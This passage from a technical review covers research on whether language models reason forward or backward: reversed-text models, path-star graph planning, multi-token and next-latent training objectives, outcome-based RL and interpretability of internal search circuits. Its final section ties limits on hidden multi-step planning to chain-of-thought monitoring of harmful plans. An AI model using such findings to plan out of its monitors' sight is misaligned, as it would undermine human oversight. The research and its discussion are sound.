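| OpenbookQA | 45.00 | 48.40 |
| LogiQA | 29.95 | 31.03 |
| MMLU | 38.90 | 37.11 |
| ARC | 68.29 | 56.22 |
| HellaSwag | 71.60 | 49.22 |

The left-to-right model picked the answer with the highest length-adjusted probability given the question, while the right-to-left model picked the answer that made the question most probable. Zhang and colleagues consider three possible causes of the right-to-left model's successes.

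**Calibration.** Given the question "Who barks?" and the options "dog" and "cat", a left-to-right model might assign a probability of 0.3 each to "dog" and "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". It then picks "cat", because the probability for the right animal is split between two words. A right-to-left model compares how probable the same question is after "dog" and after "cat", so this split matters less.

By Bayes' rule, the second method should also account for how probable each answer is in general, but Zhang and colleagues mostly got better results without this. When they included it and adjusted for length, the two-billion-parameter model kept its lead on only one of the four tests, LogiQA. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the scoring method rather than from better reasoning in reverse.

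One direction may be harder to compute, as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its factors. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this matters much for most of the tests, which mainly involve recalling facts and simple reasoning.

**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. In the earlier example of digit products, knowing the factors 3 and 4 leaves no uncertainty about the product, 12. Knowing only the product leaves four equally likely pairs of factors, an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Zhang and colleagues propose that models do better in the direction with the lower conditional entropy. Their rough estimates, based on a single ten-token sample per question, fit this proposal on most of the tests. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, two of the four tests on which right-to-left models did better.

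To separate the causes, they trained new models only on multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. Each test question offered four products, and the wrong ones differed from the right one by a single digit:

| What the model predicts | Lowest possible conditional entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product from both factors | 0 | 99.8 |
| Both factors from the product | 1.49 | 59.7 |
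| One factor from the product and the other factor | 0 | 60.9 |

The answer is certain in the last row, as in the first, but accuracy is hardly better than in the second. Conditional entropy therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the first two rows. Division may be harder to learn than multiplication, and the wrong options were also hard to reject. When the model had to divide a wrong product, it still wrote the original factor 30 per cent of the time.

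When the equations gave the product first, as in 12 = 3 × 4, the right-to-left model became the better one, scoring 100 per cent against the left-to-right model's 97.8. The easier reading direction therefore depends on where the text puts the result of a calculation.

Conditional entropy has a more basic limit as a measure of direction. The March 2026 revision of *LEDOM* gives the identity

H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

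where X is a question and Y is a response. The difference depends only on how varied the questions and responses are, and not on how hard it is to get from one to the other. In the tree puzzle, the path has a conditional entropy of zero in either direction, so the measure cannot explain why one direction is harder there.

*LEDOM* also says that right-to-left loss is higher because the words before a token are, on average, more informative than the words after it. By the chain rule, the average uncertainty over a whole text is the same in both directions, so this can only be true of what a particular model learns.

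### Reversing tokens and reversing steps

*LEDOM* trained right-to-left models on 435 billion tokens, alongside left-to-right models of the same design. With two billion parameters, the right-to-left model did slightly better than its counterpart on two of nine tests, BoolQ and OpenBookQA, although on OpenBookQA both models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The right-to-left model with seven billion parameters did worse on all nine. It solved 1.2 per cent of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 13.4 per cent for the left-to-right model, and 1.7 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 16.8 per cent.

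These scores reveal little about backward reasoning, because reversing tokens also reverses the grammar. Take two steps from the tree puzzle:

- **Original:** 5 is below 2. 2 is below 1.
- **Steps reversed:** 2 is below 1. 5 is below 2.
- **Tokens reversed:** . 1 below is 2 . 2 below is 5

Reversing the steps changes the order of the argument but leaves each sentence readable. Reversing the tokens also reverses the word order within each sentence, so a higher loss may come from the grammar, the argument or both. *LEDOM* trained its models on fully reversed text, but its tests reversed the tokens only within the question, the steps and the answer, and kept those three parts in their usual order. The models still had to reason from question to answer, in a format unlike their training text.

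The right-to-left model was more useful for checking answers. A left-to-right model wrote 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the right-to-left model, after further training on mathematics, helped choose one based on how well the problem could be recovered from it. With this method, the model QwenMath improved from 16.7 to 23.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition, or two more problems out of 30. *LEDOM* compares the method with picking one of the 64 solutions at random and with taking the model's most likely continuation at each step. It does not test whether choosing by the left-to-right model's own probabilities would have worked as well.

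The direction of text can't explain the failures on path-star graphs, because GPT-Mini and Mamba were never trained on ordinary text and still failed in the same way as GPT-2 Large. A directional bias learned from text is more likely to matter when a model reasons in ordinary language, where grammar and familiar patterns of argument can favour one order of steps.

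## Can a left-to-right model learn the hard direction?

If the forward path is hard because of the order of writing, a better training signal should help a left-to-right model much less than the teacher-forcing explanation predicts. Published results seem to support both explanations. Several researchers trained left-to-right models on path-star graphs, but the models never did better than guessing, in one case after 100 million puzzles. Other researchers' models reached almost perfect accuracy with ordinary next-token prediction.

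### What the conflicting studies did differently

The largest negative result comes from *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), a follow-up to Frydenlund's 2024 paper *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*. The table compares both papers with the original experiments and those of Trainin and colleagues. All the models were given shuffled edges and wrote the forward path.

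| Study | Training puzzles | Loss covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | 200,000, repeated | Path | Guessing rate |
| *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* | 2 million, up to 100 passes | Path | No run out of 11 succeeded, with two to five arms |
| Frydenlund | 100 million, newly generated | Path | No run out of 5 succeeded, even on nine-node graphs |
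| Trainin and colleagues | Up to 50 million, newly generated | Path | Did not converge |
| Trainin and colleagues | Up to 50 million, newly generated | Prompt and path | Above 95% on most graphs |

Frydenlund's models failed after training on twice as many puzzles as Trainin and colleagues used, so the amount of data does not explain the disagreement. Model size may have contributed, since Frydenlund's models were much smaller, with eight layers of width 64 instead of twelve of width 384. But in the last two rows, Trainin and colleagues compare models of the same size, changing only whether the loss included the prompt.

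It is surprising that the prompt should matter so much, because its labels are random. The 2024 paper left the prompt out of the loss for that reason. However, the prompt is not completely unpredictable. Take the earlier example in which the edge list reads

C D S E A B E F S C S A

After seeing five of the six edges, a model can work out the last one. Node A has a child but no parent, so the missing edge must be S→A. The token after the list must be the start node, S, because only S has three children, and the goal that follows must be B, D or F. Training a model to predict the prompt therefore rewards it for combining edges before it reaches the path. Trainin and colleagues suspect that the extra loss on the prompt makes the model learn the structure of the graph, but they leave the exact reason open.

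Adding the prompt to the loss leaves the order of writing and the teacher forcing unchanged, and the Clever Hans cheat still works on the path. So none of these three is enough by itself to make the forward path unlearnable.

### Excess supervision

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* shows that a transformer can represent a solution to the task, which rules out another possible explanation for the failure. It does this with a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. The program solves the task with a causal mask, but it is complicated because information can only move to later positions. Joining F→G to G→H takes one rule if F→G comes first in the list and another if it comes second.

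The order of the edges also affects training. Frydenlund shuffled the arms together but kept each arm's edges in order from the start node. With five nodes per path, all five runs succeeded on graphs with two, three or four arms. With seven nodes per path, no run succeeded on graphs with four or five arms. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from reading the edges under a causal mask, not from the order in which the model writes its answer.

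The 2024 experiments support the same conclusion. An encoder-decoder model, which reads the prompt in both directions but writes from left to right with teacher forcing, learned fully shuffled graphs in up to five of 11 runs. It succeeded only when each batch repeated the same graph with different goals, which made it harder to fit the training data through chance associations between labels. Such associations are easy to find in a large space of puzzles. There are about 7 × 10¹⁷ ways to label a puzzle with two arms and five nodes per path using 100 labels, but only 362,880 using nine. Frydenlund switched to the smaller set in 2025 and generated new puzzles throughout training, but the standard task remained unlearnable.

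Frydenlund calls the remaining problem *supervision adulteration*, meaning that training gives the model so much information that it no longer has to learn the task. On the path S, E, F, G, H, the extra information is the correct earlier nodes, which make the cheat possible. Frydenlund argues that training has to include easier versions of the hard problem, such as finding G from H, but does not have to remove the cheat.

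The 2025 paper tests several ways of providing them:

- **Masking.** Training hides some of the earlier path nodes or replaces them with random ones. If E and F are hidden, the model can find G by looking up the parent of H.
- **Predicting the rest of the path.** At each step, an additional loss asks for all the remaining nodes, either as an unordered set or in order of distance.
- **Varying the goal.** The prompt may name any node on the arm as the goal, although the model still writes the whole arm. If it names F, then E is only one lookup away.
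- **Adding branches.** The model trains mostly on trees with side branches, which contain smaller versions of the choice at the start, and then takes its test on ordinary path-star graphs.

The ordered version of the second method, *ranking into the future*, worked best. Let σ(j) be the score the model gives to node j. For every pair in which j comes before k on the remaining path, the method adds the penalty

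max(0, 1 − (σ(j) − σ(k)))

When the model must choose an arm, this rewards it for scoring E above F, F above G and G above H. A similar penalty keeps all four scores above those of the nodes in the other arms.

The table gives the share of five runs that reached 95 per cent accuracy on graphs with three arms:

| Training | 5 nodes per path | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | – | – |
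| Masking and replacement in blocks | 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Remaining nodes as a set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ranking into the future | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 15 nodes, even ranking did not reach 95 per cent within 100 million puzzles. However, all of its runs were above the guessing rate and might have succeeded with more training.

Varying the goal most clearly tests whether the cheat must be removed, because it leaves every node after the first just as easy to copy from the edge list. This change succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, but in only three of 20 with a fixed set of one million puzzles, 100 labels and the goal after the graph, as in the original design. A researcher who tried it once in that setting would probably have concluded that it does not work.

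In one of Frydenlund's failed experiments, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm, sorted by label, before writing the path. In one version, it learned to write the correct first node of each pair but guessed the last one, although the route between them has no junctions. Across all versions, the model learned the task in only four of 80 runs. The models that failed could not follow several edges within a single prediction, even in the direction of the arrows.

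Frydenlund takes these results as evidence against the broad claim that next-token prediction cannot learn to plan. They refute that claim for small path-star graphs, since masking, varied goals and trees all keep next-token training and left-to-right writing. The results are much easier to reconcile with Bachmann and Nagarajan's mechanism, because each change restores some of the intermediate problems that the cheat had made useless.

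### Predicting one extra token

*Multi-token prediction* adds such problems without changing the puzzles. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* uses a version in which one network has k output heads. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. For a text of T tokens, the training error is

−(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

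where m runs from 1 to k. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. The model trains with teacher forcing throughout, and when it writes an answer it uses only the first head, one token at a time.

With two heads, the path S, E, F, G, H gives these targets:

| Path so far | First head | Second head | Lookups from the goal to the second head's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | E | F | 2 |
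| S, E | F | G | 1 |
| S, E, F | G | H | 0 |

The first head can still predict F and G by following one edge. The second head's targets require increasingly long traces from H, and the next trace takes three lookups to find E.

On graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, a 16-million-parameter model with two heads reached 100 per cent accuracy after training on 500,000 puzzles. With ordinary training it stayed at 50 per cent, regardless of the number of puzzles. The results are averages over three runs.

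To check whether the second head helps only by getting around the cheat, the researchers trained models on small binary trees, where the cheat does not work. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small models. The comparison is less informative for large models with enough data, because they could memorise nearly every possible tree puzzle.

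The researchers also tried two tasks without a graph, the number game Countdown and 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Heads | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
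| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on 3-SAT is large, but the formulas had 45 clauses and only seven variables, so there were just 128 possible assignments. On Countdown, a second head made almost no difference, and seven heads added less than five percentage points. The Countdown figures are the best results during training, not the final ones. Neither task has a path that becomes unambiguous in reverse. The improvements show that the extra targets can help a model take later tokens into account, but they don't show that the model works backward.

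### A circuit with two layers

The theoretical part of the paper studies a much smaller problem, with two arms and three nodes per path. Suppose the edges are S→A, S→C, A→B and C→D, and the goal is D. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the start:

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
token      S  A  C  D  A  B  S  C  D  S
```

The model has to write C next. A transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can find it as follows.

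In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it. Position 10 therefore copies the goal, D, from position 9. Position 4, which holds D as the child in the edge C→D, copies the parent, C.

In the second layer, position 10 uses the D it has picked up to search the prompt for a matching token. There are two, at positions 4 and 9, and a learned penalty excludes position 9. The model then retrieves C, which position 4 picked up in the first layer.

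This is the two-layer parent lookup described earlier, and the network can represent it under either training objective.

### Why the extra target helps training

In the simplified model, the second head reads the output of the first layer directly. Its target is D, the node after next, which is always at position 9 in the prompt. The second head's error therefore trains the first layer to look one position back, whatever state the second layer is in.

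At the start of training, position 10 gives equal weight to all ten positions. According to the equations in the proof, the score for looking one position back then grows at a rate of 0.4, while the score for each longer distance falls at a rate of 0.0375. The gap widens until nearly all the weight is on the previous position. The proof assumes that attention scores depend only on the distance between positions, so the change that makes position 10 attend to the goal also makes position 4 attend to its parent.

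Once the first layer works, the second has to solve a simple matching problem. The proof freezes the first layer and shows that continuous-time gradient descent makes the second layer attend to the goal's position in the edge list.

Ordinary training has only the first head, whose error reaches the first layer through the second layer. An untrained second layer gives all ten positions equal weight, so the prediction is an average of what the first layer has collected at each position. C becomes more likely in that average when the first layer looks at positions that might contain C. Position 9 never contains C, because it always holds the goal. The first update therefore moves the scores in the opposite direction from what the circuit needs, lowering the score for looking one position back and raising the score for every longer distance about half as fast.

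The researchers describe this as structurally preventing the circuit from forming, which goes further than their proof. The proof gives only the direction of the gradient at the start of ordinary training. Trainin and colleagues' left-to-right models eventually learned longer paths, so a bad initial direction need not be permanent, at least in larger networks with a loss on the prompt. The positive result is also limited because it applies to training the two layers one after the other, whereas the researchers trained everything together in their experiments.

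Three-node paths lack the main difficulty of longer ones. With three nodes, the choice takes one lookup from the goal, and the extra target is the goal itself. With five nodes, the choice takes three lookups, and the second head must predict an intermediate node, whose position in the prompt varies. The proof does not explain how the network learns to combine those lookups.

The circuit also does not solve the whole three-node task. When C replaces S at position 10, the first layer still picks up D from position 9, and the model writes C again when it should write D. As the attention scores grow, the loss on this token also grows, and the gradient that could correct it vanishes. The paper acknowledges this failure, but its stated bound on the total loss goes to zero, which cannot be right if the total includes this token.

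Results from a standard eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters give the idea some support in a less artificial setting. On graphs with five arms and five nodes per path, ordinary training reached 97 per cent accuracy on the one million training puzzles but only 20 per cent on new ones. Training with three heads reached 100 per cent on both. When choosing the first node, the three-head model attended strongly to the goal in its middle layers, while the ordinary model attended mainly to the start.

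### Predicting the next internal state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a different training target. Let hₜ be the vector in the transformer's final layer after it has read token t. During training, a small additional network receives hₜ and the correct next token and predicts hₜ₊₁. The transformer still learns next-token prediction with teacher forcing, and it can generate text without the small network.

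In the path-star graph, the vector after S and the token E must be enough to predict the vector after E, and that vector must give F as the next node. The small network cannot look up E→F because it has no access to the edge list. The vector after S therefore has to contain information about the route beyond E, and the single-edge cheat no longer satisfies the whole objective. In principle, the vector could store every arm, but storing only the arm that leads to the goal takes less space.

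Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, each vector is a *belief state*, meaning it contains everything in the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest. The vector gives the probabilities of the next token, and the vector and that token together give the next vector, so repeating these steps gives the probabilities of the whole continuation. Next-token prediction alone does not guarantee a belief state, because the model can use attention to retrieve missing information from the prompt at every step. The theorem assumes exact prediction and does not guarantee that training will achieve it.

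With as few puzzles as in the original experiments, the method's accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent on all three graphs tested: two arms with ten nodes each, five arms with five nodes each, and seven arms with seven nodes each. Multi-token prediction did not match this, although both methods looked equally far ahead during training. The small network applied its prediction enough times to reach the goal from the start node.

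On Countdown, the model trained with next-token prediction solved 33.1 per cent of problems. With eight steps of additional prediction, the model trained with the new objective solved 58.7 per cent, and the one trained with multi-token prediction solved 57.3 per cent. The gap was much larger with one additional step, where the new objective scored 54.8 per cent and multi-token prediction 39.2 per cent. These scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because this test used target numbers that were absent from training and gave the model eight blank tokens before its answer.

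### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning does not use teacher forcing. The model writes its own steps, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, the reward depends only on the final answer.

The puzzle has two separate chains of n nodes each. The prompt names a node on one of them, and the model has to find the end of that chain. It may write any number of nodes along the way, and stops when it writes the end of either chain. The puzzle shows what a model can learn when nothing corrects its intermediate steps, but it does not test the hard direction, because the chains have no junctions and every step along the arrows is a single lookup.

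The analysis concerns one layer of simplified attention. At first, the model slightly prefers to move in the direction of the arrows, but it also moves backward and jumps between chains. Suppose that a fixed share c of the training problems start within some fixed distance of the end. Then, after a training time of order

n² / (c ε²)

each step follows the arrows with probability at least 1 − ε, even on problems that start much further away. The proof also requires the remaining problems to be long, although the experiments work without this condition.

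If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, the model's behaviour changes by less than ε until the training time reaches

ε² e^(κn)

where κ is a positive constant. The reason is that an untrained model almost always jumps somewhere on a long route. After such a jump, by symmetry, it is equally likely to finish at either end. Small improvements in the steps then have almost no effect on the reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. On short problems, the model sometimes gets through without jumping, and a correct answer says something about the steps that led to it.

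The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9 per cent accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 per cent, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 per cent.

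In a version where the relevant equations form a single chain, the researchers had a language model label 100 of the trained model's correct solutions. In 98 of them, the trained model first traced the chain back from the requested variable and then computed the values forward. A model allowed to write intermediate steps can therefore learn this two-stage solution without examples of it, although general pretraining may have prepared it to do so.

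For the path-star task, the theorem suggests that an outcome reward alone is not enough. A model that guesses among a few arms will sometimes receive a reward, but it may not learn which lookups would have identified the right arm. Easier problems help here for much the same reason as in Frydenlund's supervised experiments.

### Separating the signal from the order

These results suggest that the training signal explains outright failure. Changing the loss or the data lets models learn the forward path while still writing from left to right. It remains unclear why diffusion models need so many fewer examples.

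An experiment could separate the effects of signal and order by counting the examples needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy under each combination:

| Training signal | Writes from left to right | Writes from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | Many examples | Few examples |
| Every pattern of masked nodes | Unknown | Few examples |

Researchers could fill the empty cell by training a diffusion model as usual and testing it at regular intervals while forcing it to write one node at a time from left to right. The model should reach 95 per cent about as early as when it chooses its own order if the signal accounts for the difference, and much later if the order matters. Training a causal transformer with the same masks would show whether reading the prompt in both directions also contributes.

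The answer may depend on the length of the path. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, bidirectional models trained on masked paths filled in a five-node path all at once as accurately as in several steps, so they must have learned to make the first choice without writing the later nodes. On 20-node paths, Trainin and colleagues' diffusion model lost most of its accuracy when it wrote eight nodes at a time. The experiment should therefore use the same network on paths of increasing length. Suppose left-to-right writing needs more examples only on the longer paths. Then a good signal is enough as long as the network can do the lookups internally, and the order of writing matters once it cannot.

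## Do models that write forward work backward internally?

A model that writes the forward path correctly has to identify the right branch before it writes any later node, but the written answer does not show how it did so. In the path-star graph with the correct path S, E, F, G, H, the model could choose E by tracing back from H, or by following every arm outward from S and picking the one that reaches H.

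Evidence about these hidden steps can support three claims:

- **Early goal:** the network represents H when it chooses E.
- **Intermediate steps:** at that point it also represents F and G, which it has not yet written.
- **Backward order:** it finds G first, then F, then E.

In a graph puzzle, finding an early representation of the goal, H, is almost trivial because the prompt names it. Finding representations of nodes F and G is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the model searched backward from H or forward from S, since a forward search passes through the same nodes.

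### Climbing one level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues examined the internals of a transformer trained on the tree puzzle to see how it chose its steps. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes to write the path from the root to a leaf without writing any other steps first. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the whole path correctly 99.7 per cent of the time.

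In their format the root comes last, so the running tree reads

2→5, 1→3, 3→6, 1→2, 3→7, 2→4; goal 5; root 1

The network makes its first choice at the last position, which holds the root. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the process layer by layer:

| Layer | What the attention head does | Result in the running tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, and the goal to the last position | The position of 5 in the edge 2→5 now holds both 2 and 5, and the last position holds 1 and 5 |
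| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in the goal and copies its parent | The last position also holds 2 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies its parent | The climb reaches 1, the current node |

The network now has the whole route and writes 2. That makes 2 the current node, and the climb starts again from the goal. This time the parent of 5 is the current node, so the network writes 5.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the name *deduction heads* for the attention heads that climb the tree. These work like induction heads, but copy what came before the matching token instead of what came after it. The two-layer circuit that forms under multi-token prediction performs one such lookup, while the six-layer network performs several in a row.

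The first layer only joins the two ends of each edge, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, which is five here.

### Testing the account

Brinkmann and colleagues checked the first layer with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal vectors. If it succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain that fact in an easily readable form. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1.

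A probe at the child's position scored 0.11 at identifying the edge before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score reached only 0.19, because the causal mask hides the child, which comes later in the prompt. Another probe tested whether the goal could be identified at the positions where the network writes the path, and its score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

Like the distance clusters in Trainin and colleagues' left-to-right model, a probe cannot show whether a network uses the information the network contains. *Activation patching* tests this by changing the network's internal vectors as it runs. Researchers save vectors from one prompt, insert them into a run on another prompt and measure how the output changes. If it shifts, those vectors affect the output.

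*Causal scrubbing* also swaps vectors, but only where the proposed explanation predicts that the swap will make no difference. In the running tree, the head in layer 2 should contribute only the goal's parent, 2. Its output should therefore be interchangeable with the output of the same head for any other tree in which the goal's parent is 2, even if the goal and all the other edges are different. In general, the head in layer ℓ should supply the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. The score is

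(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, and L_model is the loss of the original network. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm.

The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. This result is strong evidence that the network works backward, because it links each layer to a particular distance from the goal. A network that searched outward from the root would fail the test because its early layers would depend on nodes near the root.

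### Paths longer than five edges

On longer paths, the first four layers still passed the test, but the last two failed. After the swap, the network made confident wrong predictions, so its last two layers must do something other than climb.

The network does part of its backward reasoning at positions it no longer needs for other purposes, such as commas and parent nodes whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *register tokens*. While the network moves up the tree from the goal at the last position, it moves up from other nodes at the register tokens. The final layers then combine the resulting pieces.

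For example, suppose the path is A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H and the goal is H. After four layers, the last position has collected H, G, F and E. If a register started at E, it has collected E, D, C and B by then. The fifth layer can match the two copies of E and bring D, C and B to the last position. The sixth can then find A, so the network covers seven edges with six layers.

This works only if a register happens to start from a useful node. The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from using the goal to choose where to start. Each register tends to start from a fixed label, so the one at position 36 usually starts from node 6. Since the labels are random, that node could be anywhere in the tree. If the node is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list, the register starts from another node.

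A probe recovered the partial paths from the registers with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then used activation patching to replace the register vectors with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it clearly changed the predictions on longer ones. The network therefore uses these partial paths, which also run backward but don't start from the goal.

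The last two layers also provide a fallback for paths that the network cannot fully trace. Their heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each attended edge lowers its child's score and raises its parent's score, and every node already on the path loses some score.

Suppose each effect has size 1 and the current node of the tree in the running example is node 1. The heads skip the edges 1→2 and 1→3. The other four edges lower the scores of nodes 4, 5, 6 and 7 by one point each and raise those of nodes 2 and 3 by two points each. The network can rule out the leaves, but nodes 2 and 3 are tied. If one child of the current node were a leaf and the other had children, the one with children would score higher.

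This is often a good guess in 16-node trees. A path of ten edges uses 11 nodes, which leaves only five for all the wrong branches. Some of the 99.7 per cent accuracy may therefore come from guesses based on the shape of the tree rather than from complete routes.

The analysis covers one small network, and the input format makes the task easier by using separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child. The training prompts listed edges in shuffled order, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed them from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with different registers.

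### Merging paths in parallel

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues describe networks that can double the distance they cover with each layer, which is faster than climbing one edge per layer. They trained six-layer transformers on directed graphs without loops, with up to 41 nodes, in which a node could have several parents and several children. The task was to predict the next node on a route from the start to the goal.

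In such a network, each node's position stores a set of other nodes, which can be the nodes it leads to or the nodes that lead to it. Each layer merges sets that overlap. If the position of node I stores that node E leads to it, and the position of E stores that node A leads to it, one merge connects A to I. If each of the two original links covers four edges, the new link covers eight.

To find this method, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered individual tokens and positions in the prompt to see what information each important weight depended on. In almost all of the graphs they examined, they found an unbroken chain of merges along the route, but they found no such chains in an untrained network. This is good evidence that the trained networks use intermediate connections.

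The direction of the search is less clear. In one network, the nodes on the route copied information from nodes one edge closer to the start in the first two layers, two edges closer in the third and four edges closer in the fourth. Saparov and colleagues describe this as searching backward from the goal. The goal's position did receive information about nearby nodes before distant ones, but the positions of all the other nodes on the route did too, so the search ran backward from all of them at once.

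A second network copied mostly in this direction in its first and fourth layers, but in the opposite direction in its second and third. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on a network's random starting weights. However, the first network's training data had routes of up to 20 edges and the second's had routes of up to 12, so the training data could also explain the difference.

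These networks also had no causal mask, so the tokens for every edge could attend to the goal from the first layer on. A model that reads and writes from left to right may not use the same internal method. Saparov and colleagues also trained ordinary left-to-right transformers, which had similar trouble with larger graphs, but did not analyse the direction of search in those models.

### When larger graphs defeat training

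Whether a network learned to search depended heavily on its training data. Long routes are extremely rare in ordinary random graphs, and a model trained on these graphs did poorly on long routes. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a training set in which every search distance was equally common, and added edges that made simple heuristics useless. A model trained on this set was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

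That success did not extend to larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models with 14 random seeds for each maximum graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of models that learned the task within 236 million examples fell towards zero. Making the models bigger did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau sooner but did not reliably need fewer examples to get past it.

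Written search had a similar limit. The three-layer models that continued depth-first searches also found the task harder to learn as the graphs grew.

### How many hidden steps training can discover

The successful training sets mixed easier and harder problems. Brinkmann and colleagues' trees contained both short and long paths, and Saparov and colleagues' graphs covered every search distance. A network could learn one lookup on an easy problem and reuse it on a harder one. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis removed this mix by training each model on path-star graphs with arms of a single length. The model had to name only the first node of the correct arm.

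The table shows the longest arms on which each model did better than chance, for at least one number of arms:

| Model | Preparation | Edges per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

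Xu, Jettkant and Ruis count each edge as a planning step. An arm of three edges takes two parent lookups by the count used for the tree puzzle, because the first node is two edges above the goal. The researchers turned off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so that it could not write intermediate steps before answering. Without examples in the prompt, it could plan five edges ahead.

The result for the small transformer does not contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose models never learned the first node by itself. Their shortest paths had four edges, and the small transformer also failed at that length, even with 16 or 32 layers. Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbed five edges with only six layers, so the obstacle was learning the method rather than a lack of layers to carry it out.

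The exact limits are uncertain. Qwen3-32B solved five-edge graphs with four or five arms but failed on those with two, three or ten. A fixed limit on the number of lookups would not produce that pattern, so chance in training probably played a part. The fine-tuning sets were also small, with 10,000 examples for the smaller Qwen models, 2,000 for the larger ones and 100 for GPT-4o. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis acknowledge that more data might raise the limits but think it is unlikely to remove them.

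### Signs of tracing back

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also studied how the small transformer chose an arm by measuring how much of its attention to the edge list fell on the correct one. Attention spread evenly over k arms would give a share of 1/k. The share was close to 1/k whenever the model failed, and clearly higher when it succeeded with three or more arms. In successful runs with four or five arms, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers attended to nodes progressively closer to the start.

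On graphs with two arms, the model succeeded without any such pattern. It may have followed one arm outward and chosen the other if the first did not reach the goal. The attention maps therefore suggest backward order only for graphs with more arms. They are also weaker evidence than causal scrubbing, because the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the answer changed.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes also suggest that they work backward. When Qwen2.5-7B was tested on longer arms than it had trained on, 95 per cent of its errors were nodes on the correct arm but too far from the start. If the correct path is S, E, F, G, H, one such error would be F instead of E. A backward search from H would stop at F if it ran out of steps before reaching E, whereas a forward search from S would be more likely to choose the wrong arm.

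Models had much less trouble when they could write the trace, even on arms of 20 edges. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tried to train the small transformer to do the written steps internally. They trained it to write H, G, F, E, then only G, F, E, and so on until it wrote E alone. This raised its limit from three edges to six on graphs with two arms, but the limit stayed at three on graphs with three to five arms.

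In the final stage, the model must output the same single node that it had failed to learn directly. The longer traces thus taught it a method that it could partly carry out without writing out the steps. But the training examples supplied the backward order, so this success does not show that a model would find that order by itself.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis see the limits on hidden planning as encouraging for *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. If a model cannot plan far ahead internally, it has to write down more of its plan. They leave open whether the same limits apply to other kinds of reasoning.

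### What a model knows before its chain of thought ends

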